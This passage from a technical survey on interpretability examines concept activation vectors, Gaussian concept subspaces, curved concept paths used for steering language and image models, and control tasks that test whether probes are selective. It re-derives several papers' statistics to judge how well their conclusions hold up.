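5. New "sampled" vectors come from this distribution, usually from within one standard deviation of the average.

The Gaussian is centered on one point and spreads along every coordinate of the layer, so despite the name it is not a subspace in the sense of the previous section.

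The experiments used Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Gemma-7B, which are now several generations old. Cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular vectors, was about 0.8 to 0.9 between observed vectors, above 0.93 between sampled vectors, and usually 0.88 to 0.93 between an observed vector and a sampled one. Zhao and colleagues present this as evidence that the sampled vectors represent the concept faithfully.

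However, the construction nearly guarantees these numbers. If the observed vectors have length one and an average similarity of c, their average has a squared length of c and their total variance is 1 − c. Keeping each coordinate within one standard deviation leaves about 29% of that variance. The expected similarity between sampled vectors is then about

c / (c + 0.29(1 − c)),

which is 0.93 for c = 0.8 and 0.97 for c = 0.9. The same reasoning gives 0.86 to 0.93 between observed and sampled vectors. Any 1,000 vectors with the same average similarity would give similar results, whatever they represented.

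The sampled vectors were usually as accurate as the observed ones or slightly more accurate, especially close to the average. But each observed vector was tested on the roughly 8,000 texts left out of its training sample, whereas the sampled vectors were tested on all 10,000 texts, the same texts from which the Gaussian was derived. An advantage near the average would also be expected if distance from the average is mostly error, because averaging many classifiers cancels some of their errors.

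Concepts from the same category had similar vectors, most clearly the four sports events. The texts may partly explain this. The prompts to GPT-4o used the term "negative samples", and the negative text printed for each sports concept describes something going wrong, such as a marathon whose water stations ran dry, while the positive texts describe excited crowds. The classifiers may therefore have learned to tell good news from bad. The Gaussian can't show this flaw, because all 1,000 classifiers use the same texts.

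### Steering towards joy

Zhao and colleagues also used the vectors to steer Llama-2-7B. They asked the model for angry film reviews and shifted its representations towards "joyful" at nine strengths. GPT-4o then rated each review from 0 to 10 on how joyful it was and on how repetitive or chaotic it was. In the table, "disorder" is the second rating at the strength that gave the most joyful reviews.

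| Vector | Highest joyfulness | Disorder at that strength | Average joyfulness over nine strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 1.80 | 5.44 | 1.33 |
| Gaussian, within 1 standard deviation | 2.98 | 4.86 | 1.76 |
| Gaussian, within 2 | 2.63 | 5.85 | 1.92 |
| Gaussian, within 3 | 2.57 | 5.63 | 1.88 |
| Gaussian, within 4 | 2.72 | 6.80 | 1.81 |
| Gaussian, within 5 | 2.46 | 4.77 | 1.69 |
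| One classifier fitted to all the texts | 3.02 | 5.92 | 2.01 |

Zhao and colleagues conclude that vectors from within one standard deviation best balance joyfulness and fluency. The single classifier produced slightly more joyful but more disordered text.

The five Gaussian rows suggest that such differences are mostly noise. For each row, Zhao and colleagues steered with the average of 1,000 vectors sampled from a different range of the Gaussian. Because the Gaussian is symmetrical, the five averages should be almost identical. The rows therefore nearly repeat the same experiment, yet their highest joyfulness varies from 2.46 to 2.98 and the disorder from 4.77 to 6.80. The best Gaussian row differs from the single classifier by less than these amounts.

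In the experiment, the Gaussian method and the single classifier have the same clear advantage over the difference of averages, so the advantage does not depend on the Gaussian.

### How estimation error shrinks

The 1/N rule that Wenkmann and Garreau found for concept regions also holds for CAVs, and it helps to interpret the Gaussian. With fixed positives and N random negatives, they prove under mild conditions that the vector w_N from a penalised logistic regression approaches a fixed vector w_∞, and that for large N its distribution is close to a Gaussian with

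average w_∞ and covariance Σ/N,

where Σ does not depend on N. The difference of averages shows most simply why. The average of the positives is constant, and the average of N independent negatives has a covariance equal to that of a single negative divided by N.

Sampling error alone would thus produce a bell-shaped cloud of vectors, even for a concept without any variants. As the samples grow, the cloud contracts to w_∞. In the limit, the Gaussian Concept Subspace would reduce to its average, which is an ordinary CAV.

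The theorem covers only negative examples, but in experiments, adding positive ones also generally made the vectors more stable. In a small network for tabular data, changing the random starting point of the fit made almost no difference, so the variation came from the choice of examples. A stronger penalty on the weights reduced this variation, so the spread of the vectors also depends on the analyst's settings.

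If the spread in the experiments on Llama-2 and Gemma is all sampling error, the theory predicts that an average similarity of 0.85 with 1,000 examples per side should rise to about 0.96 with 4,000 and 0.99 with 16,000. Zhao and colleagues used only one sample size, so their results can't confirm this.

The Gaussian is still useful as a measure of uncertainty, because an analyst can use it to check whether the sign of a conceptual sensitivity would stay the same with a new sample. But this requires the full covariance, and Zhao and colleagues keep only the variance of each coordinate. Suppose the errors in two weights each have a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.9. If the gradient of the class output is (1, 1), the variance of the sensitivity is 3.8, and if it is (1, −1), the variance is 0.2. Without the covariance, the calculation gives 2 in both cases.

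### Separating error from variety

One test is to enlarge the samples and see whether the spread persists. The new examples should be independent, because large enough samples from a single pool of 5,000 texts would all produce nearly the same vector, even if the pool was unrepresentative.

For one layer of ResNet-50, Wenkmann and Garreau fitted curves of the form a/N + b to the variance of the vectors, where N is the number of negative examples. The constant b is the variance that would remain with unlimited negatives. Any variance that remains still needs an explanation.

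| Method | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | 4.13 | 0.00000003 |
| Logistic regression | 5.58 | 0.064 |
| Linear classifier with hinge loss | 2.12 | 0.538 |

All three methods used the same layer and concepts, so the differences in b can't reflect the variety of the concepts. They must come from the fitting methods, or from extending a curve beyond the 300 negatives tested. An analyst looking for real variety should therefore start with the difference of averages, whose variance here falls almost exactly as 1/N.

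Random samples can't show that variety because they all contain about the same mixture of variants. The analyst has to form groups that differ in a known way. For cars, the size of the marked region roughly indicates distance. The analyst can therefore fit one vector to n images of near cars and another to n images of far cars, then do the same with two random groups of n images.

Suppose the variance of each vector is 2/n and the true squared distance between the two variants is 0.5. The expected squared distances are then:

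| Images per group | Two random groups | Near and far cars |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.54 |
| 1,000 | 0.004 | 0.504 |

Error accounts for almost half of the distance between the vectors for near and far cars when each group has 10 images, but very little of it when each has 1,000. Forming the groups by size avoids a circular argument, since groups formed by clustering the vectors would be far apart by construction.

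This test applies to groups of images. Adding more local vectors would not remove their errors, because each would still come from a single image. If a difference persists, the analyst cannot use the test to determine whether it comes from the cars or from their surroundings, since distant cars tend to appear in wider scenes. The analyst could investigate this by pasting the same car onto many backgrounds and fitting one vector to all the copies, which Mikriukov and colleagues suggest as future work.

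## Curved concept paths and moving activations along them

Some concepts have values that form a series, such as a car's distance (near, middle or far), age, size or the day of the week. For such a concept, an analyst can average the activations for each value to get its centroid, then draw a path through the centroids in order. Adding a fixed vector to an activation moves it along this path only if the path is straight.

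### Measuring the bend

Butt and colleagues measure how far each intermediate value lies from the line between the endpoints. Let μ₁ to μ_K be the centroids of K ordered values. The direction between the endpoints is v = μ_K − μ₁, and the displacement from the first value to value k is d_k = μ_k − μ₁. The residual is

ρ_k = (length of the part of d_k perpendicular to v) / (length of d_k).

It is 0 if value k lies on the line and 1 if its displacement is perpendicular to the line.

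Suppose three centroids lie on a half circle, at (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0). Then v is (−2, 0), and the displacement from the first centroid to the middle one is (−1, 1), which has length 1.41. Its part perpendicular to v is (0, 1), with length 1, so the residual is 1/1.41 ≈ 0.71. Adding half of v to the first centroid gives (0, 0), which is 1 unit from the middle centroid, and no other multiple of v gets closer.

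Noise makes a path look more bent than it is, because every centroid contains sampling error and, in a layer with thousands of dimensions, nearly all of that error is perpendicular to v. Butt and colleagues therefore split the sample in half. Both halves contain the same true displacement but have independent errors, so half the difference between the two measured displacements contains only noise. The squared length of this half-difference estimates the noise that remains in the average of the two displacements, and they subtract it from the squared lengths in the numerator and denominator to correct the residual.

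For example, suppose the true displacement is (1, 0, 0), along the line, and the two halves give (1, 0.6, 0) and (1, 0, 0.6). Their average is (1, 0.3, 0.3), with an apparent residual of 0.39. Half their difference, (0, 0.3, −0.3), and the perpendicular part of the average, (0, 0.3, 0.3), both have a squared length of 0.18, so the corrected residual is 0.

A high residual does not show that the values lie on a smooth curve. If five unrelated values were all equally far from one another, each intermediate one would still have a residual of 0.87, so the order of the values needs separate evidence.

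### Visual concepts in a text-to-image model

Butt and colleagues applied this measure to FLUX.1, a family of text-to-image models. They list 22 concepts, including human age, facial expression, weather, the phases of the moon and the metamorphosis of a butterfly. Each concept has five values, such as straight, slightly wavy, wavy, curly and coily for hair. They generated the five images in a series from the same initial noise and changed only the words for the value. The activations came from one of the model's 57 blocks. When they removed everything this block adds, the attribute disappeared from the images.

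All the intermediate values had residuals above 0.4, and most were above 0.7. Butt and colleagues infer that at most 30% of a typical displacement lies along the line. This does not follow if the residual is a ratio of lengths, because a displacement with a residual of 0.7 then has a component along the line 0.71 times its length, as in the half circle example. Still, a fixed vector clearly misses these intermediate values.

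Their alternative, KANSteer, fits two functions. An encoder e turns an activation x into a single coordinate, and a decoder γ turns that coordinate into a point on a curve. For every pair of values i < j from the same initial noise, training minimises

|γ(e(x_j)) − γ(e(x_i)) − (x_j − x_i)|².

Taking differences cancels what the images share, such as layout and background. A penalty discourages coordinates that put the values in the wrong order. Each of the activation's 3,072 entries has its own smooth function of the coordinate.

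To steer, the method shifts the coordinate by α and adds the corresponding movement along the curve:

x′ = x + γ(e(x) + α) − γ(e(x)).

On the half circle, a quarter turn adds (−1, 1) to the point (1, 0), and a second quarter turn adds (−1, −1) to (0, 1). The same α therefore adds different vectors at different points.

The table compares the two methods. "Text match" is the cosine similarity between the change in the image and the change in the prompt, measured with the vision-language model CLIP. FID measures the distance from images generated by prompting directly for each value, so lower is better. The last two columns give the share of the displacement between values that each method does not explain.

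| Model | Text match, fixed vector | Text match, curve | FID, fixed vector | FID, curve | Unexplained, fixed vector | Unexplained, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-schnell, 1 step | 0.108 | 0.170 | 47.9 | 28.6 | 62% | 47% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, 4 steps | 0.086 | 0.149 | 38.2 | 28.3 | 49% | 45% |
| FLUX.1-dev | 0.053 | 0.110 | 46.7 | 33.8 | 54% | 48% |
| FLUX.1-schnell, fitted to the first three values only | 0.050 | 0.110 | 89.1 | 61.7 | 69% | 55% |

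The curve did better than the fixed vector on every average. With the fixed vector, hair stayed straight and then suddenly curled, whereas the curve produced wavy hair in between. The curve also worked better for values left out of the fitting. It still left almost half the displacement unexplained.

Butt and colleagues argue that the gain does not come from disturbing the activations more strongly, because the curve changed the images slightly less on average than the fixed vector did. For the fully emerged butterfly, however, the curve changed the image more than three times as much as the fixed vector, which had hardly any effect. The curve also changed the images more for laughing faces and trees in deep winter.

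The fitted curves are moderately bent. A straight line misses 25% of the variation along the curve for hair curliness and 14% for facial expression. For a half circle followed at constant speed, it would miss 17%.

Another baseline would be a separate fixed vector for each value, μ_k − μ₁, which would reach every intermediate centroid without a curve. Butt and colleagues compare KANSteer only with a single direction, so their results show that one direction is too few, but not that a smooth curve is better than four separate vectors.

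### Circles and helices in language models

Language models also have curved representations, and interventions show that some of them affect the output. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* tests the weekday and month circles on questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. The researchers moved an activation to another day's position on the circle and set the rest of the activation to its average. In the early layers of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, this affected the answer almost as much as replacing the whole activation.

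GPT-2 has these circles too, but it answered only 8 of 49 weekday questions correctly. So a classifier that reads the day from an activation cannot show whether the model can calculate with the day.

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break a line of text. A linear regression predicts the number of characters in the current line from the model's activations with an R² of 0.985, where 1 is perfect. Yet the average activations for counts from 1 to 150 form a twisting curve, and it takes six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. Both can be true of a curve like a helix, because its height rises steadily as it circles its axis, so a linear regression can predict position along the curve from height alone.

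Replacing the average for one count with the average for another within those six dimensions changed the model's line breaks. Similarly, *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) found that three mid-sized language models represent numbers on a generalised helix and use it for addition.

All these curves fit into concept subspaces of a few dimensions, but a curve describes more precisely where the activations lie. A subspace also contains points that the activations may never occupy, such as the centre of the weekday circle.

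### Straight and curved routes

Wurgaft and colleagues tested whether keeping an intervention on the curve matters. They fitted smooth curves through the centroids for weekdays, months, letters and ages in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, then compared curved and straight routes between the same endpoints. They measured how far the model's output probabilities moved from those it produces without intervention.

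| Concept | Straight route | Curved route |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths kept the outputs 2.8 times closer to normal. Wurgaft and colleagues also searched for activations that would produce a natural sequence of outputs. The resulting paths followed the fitted curves more closely than straight lines did, though the match was weaker for ages than for the other concepts.

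Moving activations off the curve can distort a model's output even when the output's average is right. *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026) describes a language model whose predictions follow a normal distribution. Moving the activations in a straight line towards a higher mean made the predictions too spread out along the way, while moving them along the curve preserved the spread.

Straight and curved paths differ only between their endpoints, so someone who wants to change Monday to Thursday can add the difference between the two days' centroids. Fitting a curve is more useful for concepts with meaningful intermediate values, but it usually requires labelled values in a known order. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) removes this requirement by learning distances from the model's outputs.

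Another option is to move in a straight line in the coordinates of a polynomial kernel, which gives a curve in the original layer. In *Curveball Steering*, Raval, Song and colleagues (2026) tested this on artificial data on spheres. On the most curved spheres, their method strayed about a third as far from the data as a fixed vector did.

Their evidence that real layers are curved is weaker. They divide the length of the shortest path through the data by a straight-line distance, which would give 1.57 for the ends of a half circle. But they measure the path in the original layer's units and the straight line between compressed codes, so if decompression doubled every distance, the ratio would be 2 even in a flat space.

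### What lies between two days

A smooth curve through the seven weekday centroids does not prove that the model uses the points between them. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) found little support in Llama 3.1 8B for the idea that the weekday circle represents continuous time. Evidence for that idea came from Mistral, where "Very late on Monday" shifts the activation slightly towards Tuesday.

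Clock times shifted the activation by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, whereas neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size. Moving an activation halfway to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, while moving it the same distance in a direction outside the weekday plane changed it by one to two hours.

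When a prompt left two days possible, the activation usually stayed near one of them and moved towards the centre of the circle, so these prompts did not fill the gaps between days either.

The results of an intervention also depend on the layer. Gupta and colleagues confirmed that the output changes smoothly when they move activations around the circle in layer 28, close to the output. When they did this in layer 2, the output hardly changed near the point for each day but changed rapidly between days. They conclude that the model has seven separate states arranged in a circle. Concepts that vary continuously, such as colour, may behave differently.

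A representation that affects the answer may still play a smaller part in the calculation than its shape suggests. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies how Llama 3.1 8B works out which month is six months after August. The model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating around the circle of months.

To confirm this, Feucht and colleagues copied part of the activation from month questions into ordinary addition problems. In more than 60% of cases the model output the predicted sum, sometimes with an extra 100. The addition happens around layer 18, but a circle for the answer appears reliably only from about layer 22. Changing a month's position on the circle at the start can therefore change the answer by changing one of the numbers being added.

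### Following a classifier's gradient

Steering can also follow a bent route without a fitted curve. *Beyond Linear Steering* trains a small neural network to recognise several styles of writing from a language model's activations. Its gradient shows which small change would most increase the classifier's score for the wanted styles, minus its score for any unwanted ones. The method takes a step in that direction, recomputes the gradient at the new point and repeats:

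h_{t+1} = h_t + η_t ∇s(h_t),

where s is the combined score and η_t is the step size, which can shrink over time. Concept gradients use a similar derivative to explain an output, but here it changes the activation.

The stripes classifier h₁h₂ has gradient (h₂, h₁). From (1, −0.8), near the lions, five steps of size 0.5, each along the current gradient, lead to about (0.79, 0.73), close to the tigers. A single step of size 2.5 along the initial gradient leads to (−1, 1.7), near the cows, which have no stripes either. But ten steps of size 0.5 lead to about (5.8, 5.8), far beyond the tiger centre at (1, 1). The classifier's score keeps rising even though the activation has left the region that the model's activations normally occupy.

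The main experiment used only one step, so each activation moved in a straight line, though the direction still depended on the input. The table gives the average rise in the probability of the target conversational tones, such as casual or empathetic, compared with a fixed difference-of-means vector.

| Tones at once | OLMo-2-7B, fixed | OLMo-2-7B, gradient | Llama-3.2-3B, fixed | Llama-3.2-3B, gradient | Mistral-7B, fixed | Mistral-7B, gradient |
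|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 | 0.37 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.46 |
| 2 | 0.13 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.12 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 0.04 | 0.09 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.07 |

The gradient method did better in eight of the nine comparisons, although the paper reports that it did better for every model and number of tones. A second classifier of the same design measured these probabilities, which may favour a method that works by raising a classifier's score. When a language model was used to judge the generated text, its results matched the classifier's on which method was better in only 10 of 15 cases, even though the researchers had picked the cases where the classifier's scores differed most.

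The advantage disappeared when both methods steered all the layers of Llama-3.2-3B at once. Across six pairs of wanted and unwanted debating styles, the best scores averaged 0.75 for the gradient method and 0.78 for the fixed vector. Allowing the gradient method up to ten steps, with a narrower range of step sizes, gave an average of 0.73. Recomputing the gradient helped when the steps were small but did not raise the best scores. Repeated large steps made the text incoherent.

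To look for side effects, the researchers tested the steered models on 171 questions from MMLU, a general-knowledge benchmark. In Llama-3.2-3B, the fixed vector lowered accuracy from 0.573 to between 0.528 and 0.555, while the gradient method left it at 0.573. The gradient method may have fewer side effects, or its single step may have been too weak to change any answers on these questions.

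## Whether a more flexible classifier describes the model

A concept classifier learns from labels that the network never received, so its accuracy depends on both what the layer contains and what the classifier can learn from those labels. A more flexible classifier can learn more, and it may accurately detect a concept that the network never uses. This objection applies to all the methods described so far and is most serious when the class alone determines the label.

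### Labels that follow from the class

Crabbé and van der Schaar deliberately chose concepts that are unambiguously tied to the classes their networks predict. In the MNIST tests, an image is labelled as having a loop or not according to its digit, however the writer drew it. In the bird tests, every photograph of a species has the same 112 labels, set by a majority vote over that species' photographs. Bai and colleagues also used these labels in their preprint.

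A classifier can predict such labels by recognising the species and looking it up in a table with one row per species and one column per attribute. It would be right nearly every time, even if the network did not use wing colour. Recognising the species is easy because training has already separated the species in the last layers.

A kernel classifier can enclose any set of compact clusters, so it can draw a region around the digits 0, 2, 6, 8 and 9, which count as having a loop. It could also enclose 0, 3, 4, 6 and 7, which form no recognisable concept. If each digit forms compact clusters, a region exists for each of the 1,024 ways of labelling the ten digits, and the TCAR scores for an arbitrary labelling would match its labels as closely as the scores for loops match the loop labels. The correlation of 1.00 for the digits therefore shows that the layer separates the digits, but not that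 it represents loops.

The heartbeats are a partial exception. All four concepts are kinds of abnormal beat, so recognising the class is enough to reject every normal beat among the negatives but not to tell the concepts apart.

Concept gradients can also reproduce the table. Suppose the layer consists of the class logits z₁ to z_K, which the network converts to probabilities p₁ to p_K. Let a_j be 1 if species j has an attribute and 0 if it doesn't. A concept predictor that recognises the species and looks up the attribute then computes

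c = a₁p₁ + … + a_K p_K,

and its derivative with respect to the logit of species k is

∂c/∂z_k = p_k(a_k − c).

Since c lies between 0 and 1, this derivative is positive if species k has the attribute and negative if it doesn't. The concept gradient for z_k is the same derivative divided by a positive number, so every attribute in the bird's row ranks above every attribute outside it. For birds with up to 30 labelled attributes, recall@30 would be perfect. If random zeros and ones replaced the real entries, the ranking would match the random table equally well.

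This doesn't prove that Bai and colleagues obtained their recall of 0.98 in this way, but their benchmark cannot rule it out.

### Random concepts as a control

Shuffling the labels across individual images, as in the permutation test that Crabbé and van der Schaar used, does not rule out a lookup. After shuffling, every digit's cluster contains both positives and negatives, so knowing the digit no longer helps and accuracy on new images falls to about 50%. A classifier trained on the real labels easily beats this, but so would one trained on labels for an arbitrary set of digits. The test shows only that the labels are related to the representations, and that relation could be through the digit class.

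A stricter control keeps the connection with the class but makes the concept meaningless. Hewitt and Liang (2019) developed this idea in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, where they trained classifiers to read a word's part of speech, one of 45 tags, from its representation in ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag and used that tag wherever the word occurred. The classifier can learn these tags only by recognising each word and memorising its tag. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

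| Classifier | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The larger neural network beat the linear classifier by only 0.1 points on the real task but by more than 21 points on random tags. Its small gain on the real task could easily come from memorisation. Dropout, a common way to prevent overfitting, did not reliably improve selectivity, whereas shrinking the hidden layer did.

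The classifiers also made different errors. The neural network often labelled words such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as plural proper nouns. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined separate signs of a plural and of a proper noun, which a linear classifier is less able to do. If so, the category of plural proper nouns came from the classifier and not from ELMo.

To test a concept, the analyst randomizes classes instead of words: they choose a random set of classes, label all their images as positive, fit the same type of classifier and compare its accuracy with that for the real concept. In the stripes square, there are six ways to choose two of the four animals as positives. A kernel classifier gets all six right, so its accuracy is 100% for both stripes and the controls, and its selectivity is zero. It detects stripes without error only because the four animals form separate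 clusters. A linear classifier can produce four of the six groupings and reaches at most 75% on the other two, which include stripes, for an average of 92%. Its selectivity for stripes is therefore −17 points, so neither classifier provides evidence for the concept.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) combines two controls of this kind. Its classifiers predict whether copying a hidden state from a language model's chain of thought into another run will produce the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a classifier could do well just by recognising the position. One control gives every position a fixed random label, and the other shuffles the real labels among states from the same position. All 50 classifiers in the main analysis beat the shuffled-label control, by an average of 0.284 AUC in Llama 3.1 8B and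 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

For the digits, the second control would shuffle labels only among images of the same digit. Those images all have the same label, so shuffling would change nothing and the selectivity would be exactly zero. To pass this control, a concept must vary within a class, as wing colour does if annotators label each photograph separately.

### Objections to selectivity

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) criticises selectivity. It agrees that classifiers need a baseline but argues that random tags make the control task unlike real language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control task it always has the same tag. The best model for the control task therefore just memorises the words, which is not enough for real part-of-speech tagging. This objection is weaker for digit and bird labels, which are also fixed for each class.

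In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), a method that uses prompts to obtain linguistic labels from a language model reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This gap made it the least selective method in the comparison, although a different test had suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that success on a control task must come entirely from the classifier. If it did, the classifier should learn the random tags equally well from any representation, but they are easier to learn from a representation that makes words easy to identify.

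Another proposal, from *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020), is to measure how compactly a classifier can encode the labels instead of measuring its accuracy. A label that the classifier predicts with probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits to encode. If the classifier has to predict each batch of labels before training on it, its early mistakes lengthen the code, so the measure reflects how quickly it learns as well as how well it finally predicts. This would not solve the problem for the digits, though, because even a random concept over ten digits takes only ten yes-or-no answers to specify. After a few examples of each digit, the remaining labels would take almost no bits to encode.

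*Understanding AI from the Inside* interprets low selectivity as a sign that the source of the classifier's success is unclear. Low selectivity does not prove that the concept is missing. Loops might well be an important feature in the digit network, but a classifier that can learn any set of digits cannot show that they are.

### Held-out classes and untrained networks

Holding out whole classes is a more direct way to detect a lookup. An analyst could train a loop classifier without any images of 9 or 7 and test it on those two digits, which a lookup table would not contain. With 200 bird species, the analyst could train on 160 and test on the other 40, preferably keeping close relatives on the same side of the split, since they look alike and share many attributes.

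This test may be particularly hard for kernel regions. Suppose the only training examples in the stripes square are tigers at (1, 1) and lions at (1, −1). With γ = ½, the concept density is −0.12 at the zebra centre and 0.12 at the cow centre, so both held-out animals are on the wrong side. This happens because the zebra centre is closer to the lions than to the tigers. A linear classifier makes the same mistakes.

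A region has the advantage that it can represent a concept that occupies several unrelated clusters, but the known clusters then can't be used to predict where another will be. Failing the test therefore doesn't prove that the network ignores the concept, because the network might detect a tiger's stripes and a zebra's stripes separately. Passing the test would be good evidence that the classifier has found something the classes share.

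A comparison with an untrained network instead measures how much of the accuracy depends on what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang compared ELMo's first layer with an untrained network that received the same word embeddings. They tested how well a classifier could identify each word's part of speech and find the word on which it depends grammatically.

| Task and classifier | Untrained network | ELMo, first layer | Difference |
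|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech, linear | 96.3% | 97.2% | 0.9 |
| Parts of speech, neural network | 97.1% | 97.3% | 0.2 |
| Grammatical dependencies, bilinear | 79.9% | 89.7% | 9.8 |
| Grammatical dependencies, neural network | 86.5% | 92.5% | 6.0 |

A bilinear classifier, which scores pairs of words, is the counterpart of a linear one for this task. In both tasks, the more flexible classifier makes the trained and untrained networks look more alike. The accuracy of concept regions would likewise be more informative if compared with that of regions fitted to an untrained copy of the same network.

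Accuracy alone can also mislead. A linear classifier for parts of speech was only slightly more accurate on ELMo's second layer than on the untrained network (96.6% against 96.3%), but its selectivity was much higher (31.4 against 20.6). ELMo's first layer gave higher accuracy than the second but lower selectivity (26.0). Choosing a layer by accuracy, as Bai and colleagues suggest, could therefore favour the layer from which the class is easiest to recognise, even if another layer is more selective.

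### Accurate classifiers trained without the concept

Linear classifiers can be accurate for the wrong reason too. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues tested this with 148 kinds of object, such as cars, dogs and buildings, in a late layer of ResNet-50. They trained each classifier on 50 positive and 50 negative images and tested it on 100 of each. Every classifier separated its training images perfectly, which is easy in a layer with so many dimensions.

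They then built deliberately wrong classifiers in three steps:

1. Train an ordinary classifier for the concept, for example "horse".
2. Collect 50 images without a horse that this classifier mistakes for positives.
3. Train a second classifier with those 50 images as its positives and the original negatives as its negatives.

No horse is labelled as a horse in the second classifier's training data, so it can learn only features that tend to accompany horses, such as a pasture. Yet classifiers of this kind averaged 74% accuracy at detecting the real concepts, compared with 81% for the ordinary ones. Context could therefore account for most of the ordinary classifiers' accuracy above the 50% expected by chance.

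The vectors of the ordinary and the wrong classifiers had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 between the vectors for "sink" and "toilet", for example. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues take the 0.62 as further evidence that ordinary classifiers rely on context. But part of this similarity results from the procedure, because the ordinary classifiers chose the positive examples for the wrong ones. The 74% accuracy is more convincing evidence because it comes from new images of the real concepts.

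To measure what accuracy misses, they propose three kinds of alignment score:

- **Hard accuracy** is the accuracy after random backgrounds have replaced the original ones.
- **The segmentation score** is the share of the positive evidence for a concept that comes from the part of the image where the object is.
- **Augmentation robustness** measures how little the classifier's score changes when the image changes in ways that preserve the concept, such as flipping it or removing its colour.

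The table compares three ways of computing a CAV. The segmentation-based vector is trained to mark the object's position in the image, like the local concept vectors in an earlier section.

| Vector | Accuracy | Hard accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier | 0.829 | 0.551 | 0.161 |
| Difference of averages | 0.804 | 0.535 | 0.143 |
| Segmentation-based | 0.633 | 0.590 | 0.231 |
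| Linear classifier, ignoring position | 0.848 | 0.571 | 0.186 |
| Segmentation-based, ignoring position | 0.728 | 0.607 | 0.225 |

The two segmentation-based vectors have the lowest accuracy but the highest hard accuracy. The ordinary classifier drops from 0.829 accuracy to 0.551 hard accuracy, which is barely above chance. Some of this drop may be because objects on random backgrounds are unnatural inputs for the network.

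Augmentation robustness is less informative. It equals 1 minus the average of |v·Δ|/‖Δ‖, where v is the CAV scaled to length one and Δ is the change in the representation. In a layer with 10,000 dimensions, a random direction would score about 0.99, because it is nearly perpendicular to almost any change. The reported scores of 0.91 to 0.998 are therefore weak evidence that a vector represents its concept.

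Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues studied only linear classifiers. A nonlinear classifier could use the same context in more complicated ways, so its higher accuracy on ordinary images could come from making better use of background such as pasture. Testing both kinds of classifier on random backgrounds would help to settle this for objects but would not settle it for the bird attributes, because a classifier could still infer those from the species, which remains recognisable when the background changes.

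### Distractors

Distractors, variation in the layer that has nothing to do with the concept, can also mislead an accurate classifier. As with the concept predictor h₁ − h₂ earlier, the classifier's direction tilts to cancel them. *Navigating Neural Space* proposes a remedy, which a small example can illustrate. Suppose the concept adds (1, 0) to a representation, while an unrelated disturbance adds either (2, 2) or (−2, −2):

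| Image | Concept | Disturbance | Representation | h₁ − h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | (2, 2) | (3, 2) | 1 |
| B | yes | (−2, −2) | (−1, −2) | 1 |
| C | no | (2, 2) | (2, 2) | 0 |
| D | no | (−2, −2) | (−2, −2) | 0 |

A linear support vector machine finds the direction (1, −1), which separates the images perfectly but is 45 degrees away from the concept's true direction, (1, 0). The true direction is a poor detector because it misclassifies B and C when the threshold is halfway between the two averages.

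The positives average (1, 0) and the negatives average (0, 0), so the difference between these averages gives the right direction. The paper calls this difference a pattern-based CAV because it comes from a regression that predicts the representation from the label. An ordinary classifier predicts the label from the representation.

To test this on real networks, the researchers made pairs of images that differed only in the concept, for instance by adding a timestamp to a photograph of a skin lesion. The difference between the network's representations of the two images is the concept's true direction for that image. Although the vectors from linear support vector machines separated the examples better, the pattern-based vectors were closer to this direction in all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16 and on all three datasets.

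They also generated pictures of birds in which one body part defines each species and all the other parts are random. A network that recognises these species has to use the defining part, so the TCAV score for that part should differ clearly from 0.5. In VGG16 and EfficientNet-B0, pattern-based vectors gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible, but vectors from classifiers did not always. In ResNet18, all the methods did equally well.

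A further experiment used the vectors to change the networks. VGG16 had learned to rely on timestamps that appeared on some of the melanoma images, and its accuracy was only 0.28 when every test image had one. Retraining it with a penalty on sensitivity to the timestamp vector raised this accuracy to 0.36 when the vector came from a support vector machine and to 0.69 when it was pattern-based. Accuracy on clean images stayed between 0.80 and 0.82. In a vision transformer, the pattern-based vector had almost no advantage over one from logistic regression (0.73 against 0.72).

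Pattern-based vectors remove only disturbances that are equally common with and without the concept. Roads appear more often in pictures of cars, so the difference of averages still includes them. This explains why the same kind of vector does well here but, in Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues' test, had a lower hard accuracy than the ordinary classifier.

### Whether nonlinear gradients inherit the problem

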